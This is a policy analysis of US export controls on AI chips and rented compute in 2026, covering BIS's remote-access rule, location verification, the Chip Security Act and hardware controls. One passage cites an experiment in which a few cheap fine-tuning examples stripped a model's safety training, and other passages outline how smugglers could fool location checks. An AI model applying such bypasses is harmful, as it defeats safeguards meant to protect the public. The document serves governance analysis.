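The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as the one that chooses TikTok's videos, if the supplier files a report with BIS. The system must be used only to rank, filter or suggest things to users. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), systems that incorporate generative models don't qualify. This makes the exemption less useful to ByteDance, which can't use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night.

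BIS also claims that many rentals needed a licence before November 2026. In its reading, the 2023 phrase "for an entity" already covered chips if a restricted company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or remotely used more than 50 percent of a data center's computing power. This older test measures a share, while the new one measures an amount, so they cover different data centers:

| Data center | Rented to one Chinese company | Above 12 million TPP? | Above 50 percent? |
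|---|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s | 600 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 H100s | 500 | No | No |
| 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | Yes, 13 times | No |

On BIS's reading, a data center whose main user is a Chinese customer needs a licence for its chips, even if the rental is below the new threshold. This would apply to a small data center built for a single Chinese tenant. The wording quoted by Holland & Knight refers to one restricted company as the main user, so it might not cover two unrelated Chinese companies that each use 40 percent of a data center.

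### Nvidia's own limit

About a week before BIS released the rule, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had set a similar limit, requiring data-center customers to do at least 51 percent of their business with companies that aren't Chinese. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) and *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* (Tom's Hardware) both relay the report. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's sales staff passed on the policy without any apparent official document. The policy applies worldwide, but only to new contracts.

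Nvidia's limit is close to BIS's 50 percent test, though neither account connects the two. Nvidia appears to count all of a provider's Chinese customers together, which makes its limit stricter than a test for one main user. But it is much looser than the new rule in another respect, because a provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit. That is about 65 times the threshold in section 744.24.

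On its own, Nvidia's limit would probably do more to spread Chinese customers across providers than to reduce their number. King estimates that about 9 million H100e were commercially available to rent worldwide. If Chinese companies rented a million of these, they would use only 11 percent of that supply. Providers that depend on Chinese tenants would have to find other customers or give up some business, but the tenants could move to providers with few Chinese customers, though moving would take time and money.

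A seller can also change an unwritten policy at any time, and outsiders can't check whether it applies the policy consistently. Nvidia has a commercial interest in keeping its customers' data centers full. It said in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware that US policy encourages cloud providers to accept business from "everywhere they can".

### Licences for five countries and tighter rules for chip factories

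The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or a US parent. BIS considers these countries especially likely to be used for smuggling chips to restricted buyers. When it reviews applications, it will weigh each country's export controls and cooperation with US enforcement, according to another article in National Law Review (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

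Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, this part sets no quotas and doesn't apply to most countries. Smugglers could move to a country that isn't on the list. But BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system, so a country that attracted diverted chips would risk losing some of its own supply. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, where shipments need a licence unless they involve only preapproved companies.

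Suppliers to the exempt American recipients must report each month what they shipped, to whom and in what quantity. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24. For example, Oracle could receive chips for its cluster in Johor without a Malaysian licence, but above the threshold its supplier would still need a licence under that section if the chips were for training ByteDance's language models.

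The reports will give BIS a running count of chips that go to American companies in the five countries, but won't show how much of that computing power Chinese companies rent. Applications from existing providers should give a first official count of large rentals, at least for the providers that choose to apply.

A Chinese company can also obtain computing power by designing its own chip and having a factory abroad make it. BIS already presumed that advanced chips from such factories were controlled data-center chips unless the factory showed otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to show this when the designer or its parent is in China, in one of the five countries or in certain others. Unless these designers have approved or authorized status, the factory generally has to treat the chip as controlled.

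The provision also affects designers well outside China. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for companies in Israel, which can't qualify as authorized designers and will need separate approval. The provision may keep Chinese companies from using a Singaporean or Israeli design firm as a front, but much of the burden will fall on legitimate designers in those countries.

### What remains open

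The two designs leave different gaps, partly because the AI Diffusion Rule counted chips and controlled weights, while the November rule looks at customers:

| Route | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad | Fewer chips to rent in most countries | Licence above 12 million TPP |
| Renting in the United States | Licence to take home closed weights above 10^26 operations | Not covered |
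| Smuggling through third countries | Licences almost worldwide, quotas for most countries | Licences for selected countries |
| Having Chinese designs made abroad | A separate rule of January 2025 | Fewer ways for a chip to escape control |
| Using Chinese-made chips | Not covered | Not covered |

The clearest gap is still inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies only to exports and to transfers within a foreign country, so National Law Review concludes that it does not cover renting out chips located in the US. In 2024 BIS proposed customer checks that would have applied to such rentals, but it never adopted them. A Chinese company that loses access to 10,000 chips in Malaysia could therefore try to rent 10,000 in Texas without needing an export licence.

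Tan thinks fear of surveillance has kept many Chinese companies away from American data centers, but they made that choice when they could still rent in other countries. If they lose that option, some may accept the surveillance, especially for models whose weights they intend to publish anyway. This would be an improvement for US regulators in one respect, because US authorities could monitor or stop the computing, but Chinese developers would still get the computing power that the export controls were meant to deny them.

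Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has recently talked about restricting data centers that US companies run abroad, though it isn't clear what he plans to do. Such a restriction would reduce the supply of chips abroad, but American cloud companies could still serve Chinese customers from data centers in the US.

BIS has kept a rule that extends its authority to many foreign-made chips based on US technology, so moving production abroad doesn't free a chip from control. Huawei's chips are harder to control in practice. BIS has claimed that using them may break US law, but Huawei doesn't need a US licence to deliver them inside China, and a Chinese customer has little to fear from an American penalty. A Chinese company could also install them in its own data center in Malaysia, where Huawei's limited production would be a bigger obstacle than the November rule.

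BIS gave up the only part of the AI Diffusion Rule that applied directly to finished models when it removed the control on model weights. The "to or for" wording replaces some of that control, because a company can't freely use a large foreign cluster to build models for Chinese customers. It doesn't cover a closed model trained in the United States, whose weights the AI Diffusion Rule would have kept from most Chinese buyers. American developers have their own reasons to guard those weights, so removing the control probably matters more for rented training than for sales of finished models.

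### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS had told companies for years that renting out computing power was not an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. Under the new rule, ordinary cloud computing still falls outside the EAR, but BIS has made a large exception for advanced chips.

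The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control goods, software and technology. BIS's best argument is that it is still regulating a good, the chip. It has long required licences for otherwise permitted items when the supplier knows they will be put to a prohibited use, such as missile development, and section 744.24 applies the same method to data centers. BIS can also point to its definition of a transfer within a country as a change in end use or end user, which means a chip can be transferred without being moved.

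WilmerHale is more doubtful because the rule may in effect regulate a service that one foreign company provides to another. The firm considers it unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for all parts of the rule. BIS has supported a bill that would grant it this authority, which makes its position look weaker, though agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

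Each part of the rule depends on a somewhat different argument. The licence for new shipments seems the easiest to defend, because a supplier is exporting a physical chip and knows how its customer will use it. The duty on operators whose chips are already installed is harder to defend, particularly if nothing about their business has changed. The claim about rentals since 2023 is probably the weakest, because BIS had published a position that renting was not an export and had never stated the 50 percent test in the regulation itself.

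If a court upheld only the first part, BIS could block new chips from going to data centers with large Chinese tenants, but it couldn't cut off the chips those tenants already rent. The existing rentals, roughly one million H100e, would then lose value slowly as newer chips made them obsolete, instead of becoming unavailable in February.

A court may not rule on the question for a long time. The 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency, so the question would most likely come up when a company defends itself against a penalty. Companies that depend on BIS for licences also have good reason to avoid fighting it. They can object more easily in the public comments, which BIS accepts until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked data centers as the main points to contest.

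Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 act to remote use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Because the bill covers access rather than shipment, it might also allow BIS to regulate Chinese customers of data centers in the United States, though BIS would still have to write a rule for them.

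## Which combinations of controls close which routes?

To keep a developer from getting enough computing power to train a large model, a government has to control chip sales, rentals abroad, rentals at home, and where chips go after delivery. US rules cover chip sales and large rentals abroad, but not rentals at home, and nobody systematically checks where exported chips are. Even all of these controls together would leave Chinese-made chips available. API rules can prevent misuse of a finished model only while no open-weight model has the same ability. After that, preventing misuse depends mostly on which weights developers have released, because controls on the use of released weights are still weak.

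### When a route is closed

A control closes a route for a user if it stops them from getting enough through that route. Because a user needs only one open route, a set of controls works against them only if at least one control closes each route that would otherwise be good enough.

A rule can leave open any route that its target can't use to replace what the rule restricts. A model API can't replace thousands of chips for training, so a rule meant to deny training compute doesn't need to cover API accounts. The same rule might need to cover smuggling if its target is a national champion, but not if its target is a start-up that has no way to find a smuggler.

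The more routes a regulator has to close, the more likely it is that at least one will stay open because a control fails. Suppose a developer has four good routes, and a regulator puts one control on each with an 80 percent chance of holding. If the controls fail independently, all four hold only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). With two such controls on every route, either of which is enough to close it, the chance of closing all four rises to 85 percent. But controls that rely on the same evidence tend to fail together. A forged certificate that fools the chip seller may also fool the auditor who checks the seller's files.

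In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) discuss a proposal to halt dangerous training runs worldwide. They compare hardware limits, chip tracing and legal rules to the legs of a tripod, which falls if one is missing. They also argue that people ignore rules that aren't enforced, and that enforcement without verification invites secret violations. So closing each route requires a rule, a way to detect violations, and consequences for violators.

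### The cheapest open route

Most controls make a route more expensive without closing it. Users then take the cheapest route still open, so a control matters only if it changes that route's cost.

Suppose a Chinese developer can get computing power in four ways. Renting costs $3.00 per chip-hour abroad and $3.30 in the United States. Smuggled chips that cost $2.50 an hour to own and are busy 55 percent of the time cost about $4.50 per hour of actual use. Chinese-made chips cost $6.00 for the same amount of work. The prices for rentals and Chinese-made chips are assumptions for illustration.

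| Routes closed | Cheapest route left | Cost per chip-hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Renting abroad | $3.00 | 0% |
| Renting in the US | Renting abroad | $3.00 | 0% |
| Renting abroad | Renting in the US | $3.30 | 10% |
| Both kinds of renting | Smuggled chips | $4.50 | 50% |
| Both kinds of renting, and smuggling | Chinese-made chips | $6.00 | 100% |

Closing the second-cheapest route, renting in the United States, achieves nothing while the developer can still rent abroad. Once the regulator has closed renting abroad, closing the US route raises the developer's cost from $3.30 to $4.50. Someone who evaluated either rule alone would therefore learn little about their combined effect.

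On these numbers, the November 2026 rule on rentals abroad would raise the developer's cost by only 10 percent. The real increase could be larger if Chinese companies fear American surveillance enough to pay a lot to avoid it.

The example also assumes that each route can supply as much as the developer wants. If only 6,000 of the 10,000 chips it needs are available to rent abroad, it must get the other 4,000 elsewhere. Closing US rentals would then raise its average cost from $3.12 to $3.60, or 15 percent. The second-cheapest route matters when the cheapest has little capacity left, which is more likely for smuggling than for the global cloud market.

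### Which controls affect which routes

The table below shows how six controls affect seven routes. "Chip licensing" means requiring a licence for chip sales to restricted companies. The columns on foreign data centers and domestic clouds assume that providers must refuse a restricted customer who has no licence, since an identity check by itself only creates a record. "Closes" means the control would stop most large users if the government enforced it well.

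| Route | Chip licensing | Location verification | Duties on foreign data centers | KYC at domestic clouds | API account checks | Limits on releasing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase | Closes: seller needs a licence | No effect: no chip to locate yet | No effect: buyer isn't renting | No effect: buyer isn't renting | No effect: buyer needs no API | No effect: buyer wants chips |
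| Smuggling | Raises cost: buyer needs a front company | Raises cost: exposes missing chips, can't disable them | Raises cost: suppliers question front companies | No effect: chips are abroad | No effect: buyer needs no API | No effect: buyer wants chips |
| Rental abroad | No effect: tenant buys no chips | No effect: chips are where they should be | Closes: large rentals need a licence | No effect: provider is abroad | No effect: tenant runs its own software | No effect: tenant can train its own model |
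| Rental in the United States | No effect: no export | No effect: chips are where they should be | No effect: data center isn't foreign | Closes: provider refuses the customer | No effect: tenant runs its own software | No effect: tenant can train its own model |
| Self-hosting | Raises cost: large models need good chips | No effect: location doesn't reveal use | No effect: one server is too small | No effect: one server is too small | No effect: no account to check | Closes: no new weights to download |
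| Distillation | Raises cost: student model needs chips | No effect: location doesn't reveal use | Raises cost: less computing for the student | Raises cost: less computing for the student | Raises cost: developer needs resellers | Raises cost: fewer open teacher models |
| Non-US chips | No effect: seller needs no US licence in practice | No effect: US can't require it | No effect: rule covers US-controlled chips | No effect: chips are abroad | No effect: buyer needs no API | No effect: buyer wants chips |

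Chip licensing, duties on foreign data centers, KYC at domestic clouds and limits on releasing weights each close a route that no other control closes, so they can't replace one another.

No single control closes smuggling or distillation, though several make them more expensive. None of the six controls affects non-US chips. A government can slow production of those chips by restricting chipmaking equipment. The Match Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, is meant to do this. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes the bill as compelling US allies to stop selling such equipment to China.

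Whether controls close a route sometimes depends on how much compute the route needs. A customer can self-host a large model on about eight good rented chips, which is far below a threshold meant for training. A regulator that lowered the threshold enough to catch that customer would also have to check a great many ordinary businesses.

### Denying large-scale training compute

A government that wants to deny a developer large-scale training compute can ignore self-hosting, because running someone else's model doesn't provide the computing power to train a new one. Distillation reduces the compute needed for training but still requires chips. The remaining routes are direct purchase, smuggling, both kinds of renting, and non-US chips.

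BIS added duties on foreign data centers to chip licensing in November 2026, though WilmerHale doubts it has the authority to impose all of them. Congress may provide some of that authority. The proposed AI Overwatch Act includes provisions against remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers, according to Eastland in the early December Bloomberg article *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

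Neither the November rule nor the provisions Eastland describes would apply to rentals inside the United States. Checks at domestic clouds would also have to cover customers registered in the United States, because a Chinese company can rent through an American subsidiary. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that providers should also verify domestic customers whose computing reaches the level needed for frontier models. They aimed to find domestic safety risks, but the same check could reveal a foreign parent company.

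Cloud checks would still miss an American subsidiary that buys its own servers, which it can do without a licence. To cover this route, either chip sellers would have to check large domestic buyers too, or the government would have to treat those buyers as compute providers, as Egan and Heim suggested in 2023.

The government also needs to know where chips are after delivery. An export licence depends on what the buyer promises, and a data center can report that its chips serve local customers when they have left the country. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* that advanced Nvidia B300 chips had been found in a data center used by China Telecom. If renting chips becomes harder, some customers will have more reason to buy smuggled ones, so location checks become more useful as the other controls improve.

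### How location verification works

Satellite navigation is a poor way to track AI chips. The signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The leading alternative measures how quickly a chip answers a message over the internet:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number.
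2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which proves which chip answered, and records how long the reply took.
4. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

In optical fiber, signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows for a distance of at most 100 kilometers:

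maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

If a chip that should be in Johor replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometers from that server. Southern China is around 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply. Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle around that server, and with several servers, the chip must be where the circles overlap.

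The method's precision depends on having servers near the chip. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested the timing part of the method on rented chips. Measurements to 30 public servers could place a machine in Sofia only within a circle of about 3,200 kilometers, which also included Reykjavik. With 168 probes around the world, one of them less than a millisecond away, they placed a B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed site and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried.

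The method is cheap compared with the trade it is meant to detect. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top of that annual range is 0.5 percent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case, which was $2.5 billion. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

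The method could be ready in as little as six months, according to an estimate cited by Transformer. Avellar and Grunewald include it among methods that would take about a year, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years.

### What a location check cannot prove

A fast reply shows that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply can mean that the chip is far away, that its owner added delay by sending the message on a detour, or that the network is slow. A regulator therefore has to treat a missing or slow reply as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of smuggling.

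Owners can also try to make a distant chip look close. Ordinary internet traffic is slower than the physical limit, so a regulator might estimate distance from typical delays to get a smaller circle. A smuggler with a fast private line could then make the chip appear closer than it is. Using the physical limit avoids this but produces a larger circle. An attacker who controls a landmark server can report false times, and one who copies a chip's secret key can have another machine answer in the chip's place.

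Smugglers usually divert chips in transit, according to Transformer. Chips in transit are switched off and can't respond to location checks, which Avellar and Grunewald consider the main blind spot of this method. The checks could still expose the diversion later if the government kept a registry of where each chip should be and when it should first respond. Without a registry, nobody would know that an unresponsive chip was missing.

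A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip. If Alibaba rents a server in Malaysia, the server still passes the location check. Location verification therefore complements customer checks but can't replace them.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, argues that chip location methods are brittle and untested at scale. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The Chip Security Act*, accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but expects them to deter large projects, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This argument is only partly convincing, because chips in one building usually share a network connection, so a single trick might work on all of them. But a large cluster is also easier to find by other means, such as its power use.

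Avellar and Grunewald recommend using several checks together. They rate each on how well it would work:

| Check | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Smugglers can forge them |
| Live video of a data center | Medium | AI can generate false video |
| Visiting a data center | High | Expensive, and inspectors can be fooled |
| Asking for random chips back | High | Needs a registry and trained staff |
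| Timing replies from chips | High | Can't see chips before installation |

The Super Micro case shows how an inspection can fail. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a facility with non-working copies of servers, complete with manufacturer labels and serial numbers, after shipping the real ones to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Switching on a few machines would have revealed the deception.

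Owners would find it harder to cheat if they had to send in randomly chosen chips. The government would pick serial numbers from its registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Data centers already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more wouldn't be very disruptive.

A small random sample of chips is enough to detect a large diversion. If the roughly 50,000 missing chips out of Megaspeed's 136,000 had left the country, ten random requests would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 2 percent of the chips were missing, the government would need about 150 requests for a 95 percent chance of including one.

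### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. It had not become law by early December, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, according to Eastland, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act is likely to become law, though the final text was not yet public.

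The Chip Security Act doesn't require location signals. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections at the approved site. A July 2025 draft (House Rules Committee, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025) also listed certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their own chips. A certificate may be sufficient for a large US cloud company, but it would be a weak safeguard against a reseller that plans to disappear.

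Rehman, who says he has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections don't have to be random, so a company could prepare for them. The faked inspection in the Super Micro case suggests this is a real problem, although the Commerce Department could still make the visits unannounced.

The timetable is slow. If the Act becomes law in December 2026 in the form Rehman quotes, the department would have a year, until December 2027, to require a basic mechanism, compared with 180 days in the original bill. It would then have until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more years to require them, so stronger protection might not arrive until December 2030. The Act would allow but not require the department to keep a registry of exported chips, even though random return requests and the detection of silent chips both depend on one.

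The requirement applies when companies export or transfer a chip, so chips already installed abroad seem to fall outside it unless someone transfers them or puts them to a new use. A government could ask their owners to install new firmware, but chips already smuggled into China would be unlikely to get it.

Industry opposition has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account.

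Nvidia's later actions support Foster's version. Eastland reports that the company will require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for US government audits. The policy would have applied to a company like Megaspeed, but it might miss a smuggler who buys servers through a distributor and never claims to run a cloud.

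### Shared customer records and host countries

Location checks count chips and customer checks identify users, but each provider sees only its own customers. A Chinese company could therefore rent 90 percent of the November 2026 threshold from each of ten providers, for a total of nine times the threshold.

If each provider told a government office who ultimately owns each large customer and how many chips that customer rents, the office could add up each owner's total across providers. Providers would not have to show their customer lists to competitors, and because billing records already contain the chip counts, the office would not need to see anyone's code or data.

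The method works only if every provider identifies the same owner. Ten shell companies with ten apparent owners would look like ten small customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest software that searches corporate filings for hidden links between companies, though they recommend it for screening buyers before a sale, not for monitoring them afterwards. They also propose independent audits of the capacity that clouds provide to customers, and rate these audits as moderately effective but untried in export control. Foreign providers would have to join too, and many would hesitate to send customer records to the US government.

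A host country has clearer authority over data centers on its own territory. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The report gives no details of how the government will check the disclosures.

Chip import counts and power use are more useful together than separately. A data center with 10,000 H100s needs about 14 megawatts when all of them are busy, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. If it has imported 10,000 chips but never uses more than 7 megawatts, up to half of them may be idle or gone. Inspectors can't tell which from these figures, but they can use them to decide where to look. Measuring power use also covers chips that the United States doesn't control, such as Huawei's.

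Malaysia's measure doesn't appear to require data centers to name their tenants, so it would help more against smuggling than against renting. It also covers only one country. US threats against countries that tolerate evasion may persuade another government to adopt a disclosure rule, but they can't ensure that it inspects data centers diligently, especially when they bring in investment.

### Stopping misuse of a model

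While a developer keeps a model's weights private, users have to go through the developer's API or a cloud company that hosts the model. A government or developer can then cover most routes to misuse with account checks, filters and good security against theft.

An API policy can't keep an ability out of a determined attacker's reach once an equally capable open model is available, even if a different developer made it. Suppose a closed provider blocks 95 percent of attempts to use its model for hacking. A blocked user can rent an eight-chip server for about $24 an hour and run the open model instead. The policy still blocks 95 percent of attempts on the closed model, but a determined attacker can get around it for perhaps $100.

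The open model's own safeguards provide little protection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. The method worked on a closed OpenAI model as well as an open one, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it. A company that offers fine-tuning of a closed model therefore has to monitor that service too, but it can also withdraw the service, an option that doesn't exist once weights are published.

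Controls are most effective when a developer is deciding whether to release a model's weights. The developer can first test for dangerous abilities, then offer the model only through an API for some months, and publish the weights once defenders have had time to prepare. If the tests reveal a serious danger, it can keep the weights private.

One developer's restraint has limited value, though, because users need only one suitable release. If five developers can each build an equally dangerous model, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of withholding it, the chance that all five withhold it is only 17 percent. A legal limit in one country has the same weakness. An American limit on releases, for example, wouldn't bind the Chinese developers who make many of the strongest open models.

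The United States currently has no limit on dangerous releases, and even the export control on weights that BIS removed in November 2026 excluded published weights. An effective limit would need at least the United States and China to take part, and other countries to join as more developers catch up.

Once a model's weights are public, governments can still regulate some uses through the companies that host it, which can check accounts and refuse requests. *Beyond Training* reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But that level of readiness applies only when the company cooperates and its users have limited skills. The paper rates none of the 20 as adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model, but not the host's own checks.

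Legal liability also works best on companies. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, EU law can make a business that deploys a modified model liable for the harm the model causes. That gives a hospital or bank a good reason to keep the model's safeguards, but a criminal running the model at home has already accepted the risk of prosecution. The remaining option for regulating such users is to control the hardware.

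### Controls built into chips

Hardware attestation lets a chip prove something about itself to an outsider, such as its identity or the software it runs. Location verification uses a simple form of it. More ambitious proposals would put a secure processor next to the AI chip to enforce rules, for example by blocking a very large job that lacks permission. One such design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG.

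*The Open-Weight Paradox*, which prefers hardware safeguards to limits on weights, suggests that a chip might cap the computing it provides to unapproved work. This could prevent an unapproved training run on thousands of chips, but it would be much less useful against a person who asks an open model to write malware, because that request takes very little computing and would be hard for the chip to distinguish from ordinary programming. Attestation is therefore more promising for denying training compute than for preventing misuse.

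A strong FlexHEG could also replace some of the other controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that it would make location checks unnecessary, since the chip would enforce the rules wherever it was. A smuggler would gain little from a chip that could not train a large model without a licence. This one control would cover purchases, smuggling and both kinds of renting in the table, but still not chips made without the secure processor.

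Foster plans to introduce a simpler version in 2027. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), his bill would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This goes well beyond the Chip Security Act, which would show where chips are but not switch them off. CAIS Action Fund, which supports that Act, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act forbids kill switches. Under the clause it quotes, the Act only doesn't require them, so companies could still add them.

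Chips that can be switched off remotely would attract hackers and worry foreign buyers. Nvidia has argued against kill switches for these reasons, and Chinese authorities have already questioned the company about the security of its chips. An attacker who took over a hardware control could also do more damage if the control had more capabilities.

The main practical obstacle is the stock of older chips. The H100 has some protection against replacing its firmware with an older version, but this is probably too weak, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so stronger controls could require new chips. Major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, according to Transformer. If work began at the end of 2026, the first suitable chips might arrive in late 2029. Companies would keep buying the old type until then. If they ran those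 chips for four to six years, they would retire the last ones between 2033 and 2035.

Older chips would become a small share of the total long before that. If the world's computing power doubled every year, chips sold before the change would make up at most a sixteenth of it four years later. But a developer needs a certain amount of computing power, whatever share of the world's supply that is. Companies sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 to 2025 alone. If 5 percent of that remained in use outside the new system, it would be a million H100e, about as much as Chinese companies are estimated to rent abroad today.

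## When is it better to leave a route open?

It makes sense to leave a route open if the regulator can watch or interrupt the activity there and closing it would push much of that activity out of sight. Rented chips partly meet this test, because a government can have a tenant cut off but can't take back a smuggled chip. But hardly anyone was watching what Chinese companies did with the chips they rented abroad, so the United States had less visibility to lose than supporters of an open route suggest. Chinese-made chips also can't replace most of the rented capacity soon. The risk of retaliation is a stronger reason to be cautious about closing the route.

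### Why a rental can be better than a sale

When a chip ban pushes a company from buying to renting, the chips stay with an owner who can end the contract. Within weeks of the November 2026 rule, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to lease data center capacity in Indonesia, and distributors of Nvidia chips reportedly refused to sell to companies that rent any computing power to Chinese businesses, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Bankers were also reconsidering a plan to finance chips that Aolani Cloud would rent to ByteDance (Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*). By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to roughly 660,000 H100s into China, and no US rule can cut off access to those in a similar way.

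But smugglers would have struggled to supply another million H100e, so without rentals many of these companies would simply have had less computing power.

Cutting off a tenant also can't undo what the tenant has already done. If ByteDance rents 50,000 chips for two years and loses access in the third, it keeps the models it trained and what its engineers learned.

### Is anyone watching?

In his May 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Tan describes four arguments for leaving cloud access open: intelligence gathering, bargaining leverage, revenue, and the risk that foreign data centers turn to Chinese hardware. He takes them seriously but expects the United States to restrict access eventually if it keeps trying to limit China's AI.

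The intelligence argument for leaving cloud access open is that American agencies can learn about a Chinese developer's abilities when it uses an American cloud, because US surveillance law covers American providers' foreign customers. They don't get this access when a company trains on Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia.

Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy. Tan notes that they have the technical ability, but considers it an open question how valuable the resulting intelligence would be. American agencies may secretly learn more than outsiders know, but most of the known rentals are in Southeast Asia, where those agencies have less legal power. ChinaTalk argues that without know-your-customer (KYC) checks or something similar, the US government can't know how China uses its computing power.

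Host governments didn't know much either. After the November rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it did not yet have details of data centers' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. An analyst at MBSB Research said operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Many operators offer colocation, meaning they provide only the building, power and cooling, and they may not know who ultimately uses the servers. Colocation makes up 84 percent of data center capacity in Southeast Asia, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

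BIS could monitor an open route by licensing it. It could approve a large rental on condition that the operator reports the tenant's owners and chip-hours, and withdraw approval if the tenant breaks the terms. Rentals inside the United States are also good candidates for monitoring, since the November rule leaves them open and American courts can enforce orders there. But Chinese companies are already looking for data centers in the United States and Europe through local entities without obvious ties to China, according to industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times. Without ownership checks, the US government might not know which customers to monitor.

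### A lever that works only once

If Chinese AI becomes much more threatening, Washington could respond quickly by cutting off rented computing power. But Tan writes that it can do so only once, and that doing so too early gives up future leverage for a small immediate gain. An early cutoff could also lead Beijing to speed up its own chip production.

But a government can lose leverage while it waits. Beijing already favors domestic chips, and once Chinese factories can supply enough good ones, a threat to end rentals will be much weaker.

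In the short run, though, dependence on rentals was growing. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that rentals abroad make up 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027. (ChinaTalk's earlier estimate was 36 percent.) A cutoff in late 2027 might therefore have hurt more than one in late 2026, but waiting would also have given Chinese developers another year to train on the best chips.

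"Only once" is also too strong, because BIS can grant licences, refuse them, or suspend the whole rule in return for concessions. Tan himself points out that the legal authority to restrict rentals could serve as a threat even if BIS never used it. BIS can reverse a rule much more easily than a Chinese developer can switch back after spending a year rewriting its software for Huawei chips.

### Revenue now, competition later

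Chinese tenants pay for data centers full of American chips. Nvidia argues that broad access also ties foreign developers to American technology.

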